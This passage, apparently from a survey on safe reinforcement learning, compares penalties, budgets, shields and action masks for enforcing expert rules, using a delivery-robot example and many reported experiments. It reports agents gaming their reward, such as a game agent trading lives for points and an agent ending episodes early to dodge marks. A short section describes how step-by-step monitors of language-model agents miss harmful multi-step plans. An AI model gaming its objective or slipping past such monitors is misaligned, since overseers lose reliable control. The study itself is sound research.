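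Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless, but it gives the agent no guidance.) To prevent harm that the reward overlooks, an expert has to change which policy is optimal, and a signal strong enough to do that can also reduce return when it is wrong.

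### Marks on actions, and rules that change

Expert rules mark actions, while Φ(s) applies to states. At the junction this makes no difference, because the marked move is the only way into A. Where both a marked and an unmarked action lead to the same state, a potential on the state can't tell them apart. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an extension that gives each action in each state its own potential, Φ(s, a). The agent then learns the values Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a) and has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions:

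π⋆(s) = the action a that maximises Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the learned value.

If "straight on" has a potential of −50, its learned value eventually reaches 90.25 + 50 = 140.25, and adding −50 restores the correct 90.25. Before training, when all learned values are zero, this correction makes the robot avoid the marked move, as the expert intended. If the programmer leaves the correction out, the marked move eventually looks 50 better than it is, so the mark encourages the move it was meant to discourage.

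According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method proposed in 2015 converts any extra reward into potential form, but later work showed that the conversion can change the best policy. The later work suggested shrinking the extra rewards during training until they no longer affect the result. If an expert's penalty fades in this way, neither its false alarms nor its correct warnings influence the final policy, as with a potential.

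The original proof also assumes that the potential never changes, so it doesn't apply when experts correct their rule halfway through training. A later extension allows potentials that vary with time. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which reviews twelve families of adaptive methods, describes the relation between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

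### A penalty learned from accidents

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) starts from another weakness of penalties: agents forget them. It studies deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q from a store of past experience. Once such an agent has learned to avoid crashes, new crashes become rare and old ones drop out of the store. The network's estimates then drift until the agent crashes again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalised examples are gone.

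Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. People only have to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The program then puts the last few states before it into a permanent store of dangerous states and the earlier ones into a store of safe states. The number of states stored as dangerous for each catastrophe is called the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores so that it doesn't forget the dangerous states. The program subtracts λ · fear(s′) from the Q-network's training target, where fear(s′) is the estimated danger of the next state and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

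This procedure produces false alarms by design. It labels every state within the radius as dangerous, even states the agent could easily have escaped.

#### How much return fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues limit the damage with a theorem about the average reward per step, η. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy π* visits dangerous states with probability at most ε. If π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, then

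η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

Under the penalised reward, π* loses at most λε to penalties. The policy π̃ is the best one under that reward, so its penalised score is at least as high as that of π*. Removing the penalties cannot lower π̃'s score, so its true score is at most λε below that of π*.

This argument doesn't depend on how the fear model works, so it applies to any penalty. An agent trained with penalties loses at most the penalties the best policy would have incurred. At the junction, the best policy incurs p once, on the second move, which is 0.95p when discounted to the start. With p at 23.9, the limit is 22.7, exactly what the robot loses when it switches to the detour. For larger penalties the limit keeps rising, while the loss stays at 22.7.

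As in the guarantee of Wagener and colleagues, only marks that affect a good policy matter. But the theorem is reassuring only if ε is small, and over-blocking makes ε large. In one experiment, Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40. Since η can't exceed 1, the limit is then uninformative unless the best policy spends less than a fortieth of its time in states marked as dangerous. The theorem also covers only the return, not the number of catastrophes.

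#### Errors of the fear model

A second theorem deals with the fear model's own mistakes. It compares an agent trained with an imperfect fear model with one trained with a perfect one. If both use the same discount factor, the average loss is, with high probability, at most of the order of

λ · (VC + a constant) / N

N is the number of training samples, and VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the fear model could fit. The loss shrinks to zero as N grows. But the proof contains a factor of 3,200, so even a simple model with a VC dimension of 100 needs more than 320,000 samples before the loss is guaranteed to fall below λ.

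More data removes only estimation errors. The theorem's perfect fear model reproduces the definition of danger exactly. If that definition covers safe states, because the radius is too wide or someone counted a harmless event as a catastrophe, the perfect model still raises false alarms in those states, and these don't count as errors in the theorem. The return lost to these false alarms appears in the first theorem, through ε.

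#### What happened in the games

In the experiments, a wide radius sometimes worked better than a narrow one. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some runs with a short radius went badly because the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a fall, when the agent could no longer prevent it. Lipton and colleagues therefore set the radius to 20. On the more successful runs, the model often gave moderate danger estimates of 0.1 to 0.5, and they suspect that this gradation helped the agent learn. A hard block can't apply a graded penalty for mild danger.

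They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agent with the fear model scored higher than the ordinary one in all three. In *Asteroids* it also lost fewer lives, but in *Seaquest* it lost them at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points. If so, it accepted the penalty for the sake of the reward, as Leike and colleagues warn can happen. The experiments didn't include a hard block, so they don't show whether blocking would have done better.

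### A budget instead of a price

With a penalty, the designer sets the price of a marked action and the agent decides how many to take. Constrained learning reverses this. The designer sets the permitted number and the algorithm finds the price. Most algorithms do this through the Lagrangian, which combines the expected return J(π) of a policy π and its expected number of marked actions C(π) into one quantity:

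L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν · (C(π) − d)

The number ν is the multiplier, and it acts as a penalty for each marked action. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, use a common way to find it. After each round of training, the algorithm raises ν if the cost was above the budget and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero:

ν ← max(0, ν + step size × (C(π) − d))

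The delivery robot can use its budget only at the junction. With a budget of 0.5, it takes the short route on half its deliveries, chosen at random, and the detour on the rest.

| Budget d (marked moves per delivery) | Share of deliveries by the short route | Expected return | Gain per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 74.4 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 85.7 | 0 |

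The robot always goes straight on if ν, the weight on each marked move, is below 22.7, and never does if ν is above 22.7. This threshold is equivalent to the penalty threshold of 23.9. The numbers differ because the penalty applies on the second move, so discounting reduces it by 5%, while the budget counts marked moves without discounting.

When rewards change, a budget limits marked actions more reliably than a fixed penalty. If every parcel becomes urgent and earns 200, a penalty of 30 no longer deters the robot. Under a budget of 0.5, the multiplier doubles to 45.4 and the robot still takes the short route only half the time. This partly answers Leike and colleagues, because a larger reward can raise the multiplier but can't lead to more marked actions than the budget allows. Even with the faulty sensor at A, the multiplier would rise until the average was back within budget.

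A budget of 0.5 limits only the average over deliveries, so it permits the full risk on every second delivery rather than making each one half as dangerous.

A budget also treats false alarms and correct warnings alike, because every marked move counts equally against it. Suppose the map also had a marked ramp that really is dangerous, using it would add 30 to the return, and the reward ignores accidents. With a budget of one marked move, the robot would use that move on the ramp and obey the false alarm at the junction.

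### False alarms use up the budget

On the robot's map, the false alarm is in one place, and the robot can drive round it. Rules based on sensors or learned from judgements may raise false alarms everywhere. If such a rule wrongly marks 2% of safe actions, an agent that does nothing dangerous still collects 0.02 × 200 = 4 marks on average in a 200-step episode.

If the agent can't avoid these marks, no policy can meet a budget of 1. The cost exceeds the budget by at least 3 in every round, so the multiplier keeps rising. Eventually the reward hardly matters, and the agent learns only to avoid marks. If episodes can end early, ending them may be the easiest way to do this, since an episode of 50 steps has only one false alarm on average. The agent would then stay within its budget but achieve very little.

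A budget of 5 is achievable, but it has the opposite problem. With 4 marks going to false alarms, the agent has room for one real violation per episode. If the rule also misses some hazards, there is room for more. Let f be the share of safe actions that the rule marks, h the share of unsafe actions that it catches, and n the number of steps. An agent that takes v unsafe actions collects f(n − v) + hv marks, so it stays within the budget as long as

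v ≤ (d − fn) / (h − f)

With d = 5, a rule that catches every unsafe action permits about 1.0 of them per episode, and a rule that catches half of them permits about 2.1.

The formula also implies that reducing false alarms lets an agent take more unsafe actions under the same budget. If engineers improve the sensor so that only 0.5% of safe actions are wrongly marked, false alarms use up only one mark per episode. With a budget of 5, the agent can then take about four unsafe actions instead of one. The engineers therefore have to lower the budget as well. To set it properly, they need to know f and h, but nobody has measured either for most experts' rules.

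The convergence theory has a related gap. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes for its constrained method that some policy stays strictly below the budget. Unavoidable false alarms can violate this assumption, as with the budget of 1. A budget of zero always violates it, because no policy can have fewer than zero marked actions. A block is therefore better for an operator who wants no marked actions.

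### How current algorithms miss the budget

Even with an accurate rule, algorithms often overshoot or undershoot the budget. Belouadah and colleagues trace this to a delay in the multiplier. A typical algorithm updates the policy many times before it adjusts the multiplier once. While the multiplier is too small, the agent behaves unsafely. The multiplier then often grows too large, and the agent becomes too cautious. Eventually the multiplier falls and the cycle repeats. Fixed penalties avoid this cycle, but a badly chosen one leaves the agent too cautious or persistently over the limit. Very large penalties also amplify errors in the estimates the agent learns from.

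The cost can also exceed the budget after an update. Zhang and colleagues' worst-case guarantee for the ideal version of their update allows an excess that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at the robot's discount factor.

CSPO reduces the delay by adding a temporary extra penalty whenever the cost is over budget. This penalty grows with the excess, and it is smaller where the cost responds strongly to changes in the policy, because a large correction there would overshoot.

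Belouadah and colleagues compared it with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and they repeated each run with five random seeds. The final results show both kinds of failure:

- In a navigation task called CarButton, four established methods ended with average costs between 32.7 and 34.8, about a third over the limit.
- In a task where a four-legged robot has to run without going too fast, a penalty method called EPO used only 13.9 of its 25 and earned a return of 2,755. CSPO used 24.5 and earned 3,232.

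CSPO stayed below the limit on average in all nine tasks, but on HalfCheetah, another running task, it was itself too cautious, at least with the settings that Belouadah and colleagues chose. CSPO used 15.5 of its budget and earned 2,008, while the method of Zhang and colleagues used 20.3 and earned 2,871.

In these tasks the simulator computes the cost, so none of the lost return comes from false alarms. A designer therefore can't conclude from an agent's excessive caution that the rule is too broad, because the algorithm may be the cause. With an expert's rule, both can contribute. The algorithm can't distinguish a chance run of false alarms from a real violation, so a method that reacts quickly to violations may react quickly to false alarms too. Belouadah and colleagues leave noisy cost signals to future work, so their results don't show how large this effect is. The experiments with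 noisy interventions discussed below address this question more directly.

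## Experiments with shields of different strictness

Experimenters can separate the effect of a rule from that of the learning algorithm by testing a shield on recorded actions before any agent trains with it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this for shields that work from camera images. They measured how many safe actions such a shield must block because it lacks the information to tell them from unsafe ones.

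These robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of their actions. An encoder first compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and the network makes its predictions from that. A shield that reads only the latent can therefore have the state aliasing problem described in the first section, except that here the robot's own software can make different situations look the same. Engineers train the encoder to help with prediction, so it may leave out an obstacle that is clearly visible in the image. A second encoder could recover that obstacle, but not one that the camera never recorded. The least-restrictive shield of Oh and colleagues never refuses a safe action, but a shield with aliased inputs can't match it without missing hazards.

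### Cells and overlap

Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the recordings contain no identical cases to compare. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

Suppose the delivery robot's short route crosses the loading bay, and its only information about the bay is the time of day. The warehouse has a log of 110 crossings. Each row of the table represents one cell.

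| Time of day | Safe crossings | Unsafe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 40 | 0 |
| Midday | 50 | 1 |
| Evening | 10 | 9 |

The midday and evening cells both contain unsafe crossings. Together they hold 60 of the 100 safe crossings, so the overlap is 60%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a shield with one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it misses no recorded hazard. The proof is short. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe actions. To miss no hazard, the shield has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1. Because it makes only one decision per cell, it also refuses the aⱼ safe actions there. The share of safe actions refused is therefore at least

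Σ aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1, divided by Σ aⱼ over all cells,

which is the overlap. A shield that refuses these cells and no others refuses exactly this share, so no larger minimum is possible.

If refusing 60% of safe crossings is unacceptable, the warehouse has two options. It can tolerate one missed hazard in ten and open the bay at midday, which cuts refusals to 10%. Or it can collect better information. Suppose a motion sensor detects no movement on 45 of the midday crossings, all of them safe, and movement on the other six, including the unsafe one. The shield can then allow the 45 and refuse the six, which cuts refusals of safe crossings to 15% without missing any hazards.

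The overlap also depends on cell size. Very large cells nearly always contain a hazard, while cells that each hold a single action would give an overlap of zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size. It doesn't limit a shield that can treat actions in the same cell differently, as the trained shields in the experiment could.

### Setting the threshold

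Those trained shields give each action a danger score and block it if the score reaches a threshold τ. Mootz and colleagues set τ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses n unsafe actions held back from training. For a target miss rate δ, they round δ(n + 1) down to get k, then set τ to the k-th lowest score among these n actions.

A new hazard gets through only if its score is below τ, which makes it one of the k lowest among n + 1 hazards. If it comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it gets through is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. With 598 hazards and δ set to 2%, k is 11.

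This argument holds for any classifier fixed beforehand, even a bad one. A bad classifier gives some hazards low scores, so calibration lowers τ and the shield typically refuses more safe actions. The target applies only to the average over all hazards, so the shield can still miss one kind far more often than another.

### A ball, a maze and a block

In the experiment, a planning program steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. One block stands at a random place in the maze and appears in the camera images, but not in the ball's position and speed readings. Each action consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes when the shield rejects an action. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The recordings cover 3,000 episodes of random actions.

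Mootz and colleagues compared three shield designs. The first trains a classifier on the latent of an ordinary world model. The second adds the safety labels to the training of the world model itself. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. All three shields had a target of 2% for missed hazards, and the planner was the same throughout.

| Shield | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
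|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

Goal rates are percentages of the 109 episodes in which the block left a way through, and collision rates are percentages of all 150 episodes. The last row combines results from two classifiers. The classifier that refused 16% of safe actions was the same type as in the other designs. For the runs with the planner, Mootz and colleagues used a classifier trained together with the encoder, which refused 19% of safe actions.

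With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a shield. On the reachable goals, every failure without a shield was a collision, while with the shield the ball collided in about 6% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%.

To test whether the shields accounted for the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block's position made the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The shield on the ordinary world model treated both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Its lack of information caused both false alarms and missed hazards. It met the 2% target on average but missed 15% of the hazards that the block created. The separate encoder's shield distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs and missed 3% of these hazards.

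The share of safe actions that a shield refuses predicts the loss of goals poorly, which illustrates the first section's distinction between actions blocked and return lost. For comparison, Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the exact position of the block. It refused 26% of the safe recorded actions, close to the first design's 30%, but the planner reached 74% of its goals with it, compared with 39% with the first design. A likely reason is that the recorded actions were random, while reaching the goals depends on the few actions that the planner proposes. A shield without information about the block may refuse moves through any place where the block could be.

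Mootz and colleagues point out that the results come from one environment and one world model. They also trained the first two designs only once each. Since they calibrated the shields on random actions, the 2% guarantee doesn't extend to the planner's actions, a gap they leave to future work. The planner didn't learn during the test, so the figures show how a shield affects an agent that has finished learning.

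### What a stricter target costs

Mootz and colleagues also varied the target for missed hazards. The table shows the share of safe actions that each shield refused.

| Target for missed hazards | Ordinary world model | World model trained with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
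| 0.5% | 56% | 54% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |

At 20% the designs are equal, so better information brings no benefit there. It matters more the stricter the target is.

The last reductions in missed hazards add by far the most false alarms per hazard caught. About 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe, or 168 in every 1,000. If the shield on the ordinary world model meets its targets exactly, lowering the target miss rate from 20% to 10% catches 17 more hazards per 1,000 actions and adds about 53 false alarms, roughly three per extra hazard caught. Lowering it from 2% to 0.2% catches three more and adds about 305 false alarms, roughly 100 per extra hazard. With the separate encoder, the same two steps add about 1.4 and 33 false alarms per extra hazard. The strictest setting is therefore worthwhile for the ordinary world model only if a missed hazard does more than about 100 times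 the harm of a false alarm.

The calibration explains part of this rise. At a target of 0.2%, k is 1, so the threshold equals the lowest score among all 598 hazards. One unsafe action that looks almost harmless then determines how many safe actions the shield refuses.

### Strict and permissive shields during learning

An earlier paper, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), varied the threshold while the agent was learning. Its experiments used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. Before each crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's lowest achievable probability of a collision in the next few steps, and blocks the corridors where this probability exceeds the threshold. If this would block every corridor, the shield permits the safest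 one, so the agent always has a move.

The strict shield had a threshold of 1% and the permissive shield 50%. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked in each state they reached. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. In a version of the game that rewarded only apples, the permissive shield with penalties did slightly better than the strict one with penalties. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the strict shield kept the snake away from apples that carried even a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

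In another version, the agent also earned a reward for making the opponent crash, so it had to take more risks. After training, Könighofer and colleagues ran each policy for 1,000 games without a shield and for another 1,000 with the strict one.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
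| Permissive, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The strict shield blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1% if a safer one was available, yet every policy won more games with it than without it, so blocking risky moves added more wins than the false alarms took away. The results in the last column are so close that chance could easily explain the differences, so they don't show which threshold is better for training.

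Removing the shield had a much larger effect. An agent that trained behind the strict shield without penalties won 698 games on its own, 172 fewer than the agent that had never had a shield. The shielded agent had never taken the blocked actions, so it couldn't learn from their bad results. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect the penalties came too early, at moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, which may have made the connection harder to learn.

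Such penalties are also hard to set. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted a fixed amount whenever a simulated robot triggered its emergency fallback. A penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often this happened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding the fallback above everything else and performed much worse at its task. They had more success correcting the action before the fallback became necessary, by moving the robot's target to a nearby point it could reach safely. This greatly reduced the interventions and lowered the return only slightly.

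### Phasing out a shield that is too strict

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that can't observe everything relevant to their safety. Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in, given its observations so far. It permits an action only if, from every state on the list, the agent can still avoid all forbidden states and reach the goal. Building the shield requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. This makes it easier to build, but also stricter, because it blocks actions that could lead to a collision even when one is extremely unlikely.

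In Evade, a task where the agent must avoid a moving robot, the shield mostly blocked actions of this kind. Unshielded agents that took them rarely came to harm, so the shield improved the average reward only marginally. Blocking them didn't reduce the reward, because the agent often had an equally good alternative or could scan its surroundings to rule out some of the possible states.

In a task with static obstacles, the shield was far more useful. An agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore received its first rewards before it had learned anything.

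Carr and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a shield after it had helped early in training. They switched it off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
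|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

These agents coped much better without their shield than the snakes did. One difference is that they kept training as the shield was phased out, while the snakes lost it all at once. Phasing it out seems to let the agent experience a few real consequences while the shield still prevents most of them.

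It also gives the agent a chance to discover false alarms. Suppose the delivery robot chooses to go straight on at the junction, and the shield makes it brake instead with probability p. If the robot keeps trying until it gets through, this choice is worth

(1 − p) × 90.25 / (1 − 0.95p)

This exceeds the detour's 66.3 when p is below about 88%. The robot could therefore learn to prefer the short route even while the shield still stops it more than four times out of five. But it would also learn to take a dangerous route if the reward didn't count accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield when the events it prevents are unfortunate but not critical to safety. This condition matters because 27 violations occurred during learning.

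### When a block opens up a better route

So far, blocking has mostly hurt the agent, but an accurate block can also lead it to a better policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch a treasure near a volcanic crater. The short path takes four moves and goes through a cell next to the crater. The long path takes eight and avoids that cell. During training the robot tries moves at random, so it sometimes falls into the crater from that cell, and after enough falls it may settle on the long path.

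With the numbers used for the delivery robot, the short path returns 85.7 and the long one 69.8. Suppose a fall costs 100 and the robot falls from that cell on one trip in ten. During training, the short path then returns on average

0.9 × 85.7 − 0.1 × 0.95² × 100 = 68.1

which is less than the long path. A learning method that judges a route by its average result, random moves included, would choose the long path. A shield that blocks only the move into the crater prevents the falls, so the short path comes out ahead again. A broader rule that forbids the whole neighbouring cell would also prevent the falls, but it would force the robot to take the long path permanently.

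In their experiments, Dey and colleagues used a shield that learns from the agent's failures, together with a second policy that teaches the agent to avoid the blocked actions. On four standard control tasks, their agent had 12% to 55% fewer total failures than an agent trained with penalties alone. A shield that learns from failures can also overgeneralise and mark safe actions as unsafe. Their classifier could mark every action in a state as unsafe after a single action had failed there, so they had to label each unsafe action separately. They also tried several thresholds for blocking actions on a task in which a cart balances a pendulum. Return and safety were both best when the shield blocked an action only if its predicted probability of being unsafe exceeded 90%.

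### The same problem in long text records

Software that monitors language-model agents can similarly lack information. A monitor that checks one step at a time can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. One that keeps a short running summary may discard details before it is clear that they matter, much as an encoder may drop the block before the shield needs it.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads both the whole record and a compressed version of it. As the test texts grew longer, the detector's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while the score of MAGE, which uses a running summary, fell from about 78% to 55%. Ordinary fine-tuned detectors did much worse on data from a different source, apparently because they had learned surface patterns in the wording of their training data.

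A method that detects more unsafe records can also raise more false alarms. Hong and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for one small language model on a set of agent records. From these figures, we can calculate that TRACE missed 22% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones, while MAGE missed 43% but wrongly flagged only about 1%. To find out which method raises fewer false alarms, researchers would have to compare them at the same miss rate, as Mootz and colleagues did in the maze.

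### Known hazards and harmless fallbacks

Mootz and colleagues could count false alarms because they could simulate every action and see whether the ball hit something. They could also replay the same action with the block in a different place, which is how they made the 600 pairs of scenes. In a real warehouse, the outcome of an action that the shield rejects usually remains unknown.

The simulated hazards are simpler than real ones, and the shields sometimes have better information than a real robot would. The block in the maze, for example, never moves. In one set of tasks, Thumm and colleagues gave their shield the exact position of every obstacle, although the robot's own distance sensor can't detect an obstacle behind another one. They did this because a shield that allowed for hidden obstacles would have been more restrictive. The same kind of shield on a real robot would therefore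 probably raise more false alarms than their results suggest.

The fallbacks are simpler too. In all 2,500 braking tests that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball stopped without touching anything afterwards. A refusal in the maze therefore delays the ball and sometimes keeps it from reaching the goal, but it never causes an accident, so the fallback's risk r in the criterion for blocking is zero. A vehicle that brakes on a busy road, by contrast, can be hit from behind.

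## Experiments with experts' rules of thumb enforced during learning

The rules in this section come from experts, whereas the shields in the previous section came from models or labelled recordings. How many safe actions a rule blocks depends partly on how the designers ask the expert for it.

Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, studied experts' rules of thumb in *Riddle Books*, an online game in which children turn word problems into diagrams. A learning program had to choose among about 100 hints for children who got stuck, in about 540 situations. Here, an unsafe action is a hint that misleads the child, and a false alarm means withholding a useful one. The game's researchers had first allowed each hint only in the exact situation its author had in mind. The results were poor, probably because this left the program too little choice.

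Mandel and colleagues then paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to set the limits. Some workers judged one hint in one situation at a time. Others used drop-down menus to write a rule for where a hint applies, and saw examples of situations their rule included and excluded. For about the same total pay, the rule writers produced 1,246 permissions and the other group produced 269. In a graded sample, 41% of the rule writers' permissions were correct, compared with 24% of the other group's.

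Mandel and colleagues graded the permissions but not the refusals, so the study has no count of the safe hints that workers left out. But one comparison allows a rough estimate. Some workers had to explain every answer in writing, while others had to explain only a "yes", which made "no" the easier answer.

| | Explain every answer | Explain only "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 32.5% | 10.3% |
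| Number of "yes" answers | 37 | 11 |
| Share of these that were correct | 45% | 73% |

These figures imply about 17 correct and 20 wrong permissions in the first group, and 8 correct and 3 wrong ones in the second, from a similar number of answers. If both groups saw a similar mix of cases, making it harder to answer "yes" removed most of the wrong permissions and about half of the correct ones. These counts are small, but an expert whose employer punishes accidents and ignores delays has the same incentive to refuse.

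A limited vocabulary can also make a rule too broad. The menus offered eight properties for describing a child's diagram, so no rule a worker built from them could distinguish two diagrams that agreed on all eight.

Mandel and colleagues guarded against over-blocking by discarding the work of anyone whose rule excluded the situation for which the expert had written the hint. A warehouse could do the same by keeping a list of moves known to be safe and sending back any rule that blocks one of them, such as a rule that forbids the last door.

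### What a mask does to the learner

Engineers can enforce the rule as an action mask. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The program exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. To mask an action, the program sets its score to minus infinity before this step, so its probability becomes zero.

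Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, give an example with three actions that each have a score of 1 and a probability of 1/3. If a mask blocks the third action, the probability of each of the other two rises to 1/2.

The mask also changes what the network learns. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust the scores after each action. If the chosen action led to a return of G, its score changes in proportion to G × (1 − its probability), and the score of each unchosen action changes in proportion to −G × (that unchosen action's probability).

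| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Change in score | +2G/3 | −G/3 | −G/3 |
| Probability with the third action masked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Change in score | +G/2 | −G/2 | 0 |

Without the mask, a success with the first action makes the third less likely, but when the mask is applied, that success gives no signal about the third action.

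### Painting cars and cutting peak loads

Stappert and colleagues wanted managers to be able to build their know-how into a learning system, because people are more willing to trust a system they can adjust. Their rules of thumb are therefore mostly about doing the job well. They tested the rules in three simulated business tasks that measure lost return, so a false alarm can cost the simulated company money but can't injure anyone.

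In the first task, cars arrive at a paint shop in random colour order. The agent can store them in a buffer with several lanes and take them out in a better order to reduce colour changes. One mask removed impossible actions, such as storing a car in a full lane. Another made the agent take out a car of the current colour whenever one was available. A third made it pass an incoming car of the current colour through an empty lane. Stappert and colleagues describe the last two rules as provably optimal. They also tried an unproven rule, storing each car behind one of the same colour.

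With the largest buffer, eight lanes of eight cars, the agent with all four masks made roughly half as many colour changes as the agent with none, but masks made almost no difference with the smallest buffer. Adding masks generally helped, and it also sped up learning. In one setting, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps before its rewards became positive, while agents that couldn't choose impossible actions had positive rewards from the first episode.

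In the second task, a company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 all day. The agent can switch off the air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time. At the end of the day, it receives a reward of 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The mask forbids switching it off unless the forecast load for the next period reaches a threshold. Stappert and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps and then tested it on 100 days. The table shows the share of days on which it succeeded.

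| Forecast noise (standard deviation) | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The zeros probably occur because an untrained agent chooses almost at random. If it switches off in half of all periods, it uses up its three chances in about 90 minutes. Nearly every day then ends with a reward of −1, and the agent has no success to learn from.

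The strictest mask did best even though it must have blocked some necessary actions. If the true load in the next period will be 1.30, the agent has to switch off. With noise of 0.20, the forecast falls below the mask's threshold of 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask then blocks that action. With a threshold of 1.00, this happens only about 7% of the time. Yet agents with the stricter mask succeeded on 61% of days, compared with 31% for the looser one, so the benefit of saving the three chances for likely peaks outweighed the harm from blocking necessary actions. However, every agent trained on the same daily load curve, and a threshold that suits this curve might fail on another.

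### The same mask helping and hurting

The third task is keeping a warehouse stocked. Each unit in stock costs 1 per period, and each sale lost because stock ran out costs either 1 or 4. Demand averages 5 units per period. Deliveries take either exactly four periods or a random time of one to eight periods.

The base-stock rule, a standard rule of thumb, is to order enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level S. Stappert and colleagues used S = 18 when lost sales were cheap and S = 25 when they were expensive. One mask allowed only orders within 10 units of the amount given by the rule, and the other allowed only orders of at least that amount. The table gives the average cost per period, so lower is better.

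| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Near the suggestion | At least the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | Random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

With random delivery times, the masks raised costs by 9% and 16% when lost sales were cheap, and lowered them by 5% and 2% when lost sales were expensive. Stappert and colleagues attribute this reversal to the base-stock rule of thumb, which approaches the optimal policy as lost sales become more expensive but isn't optimal when they are cheap.

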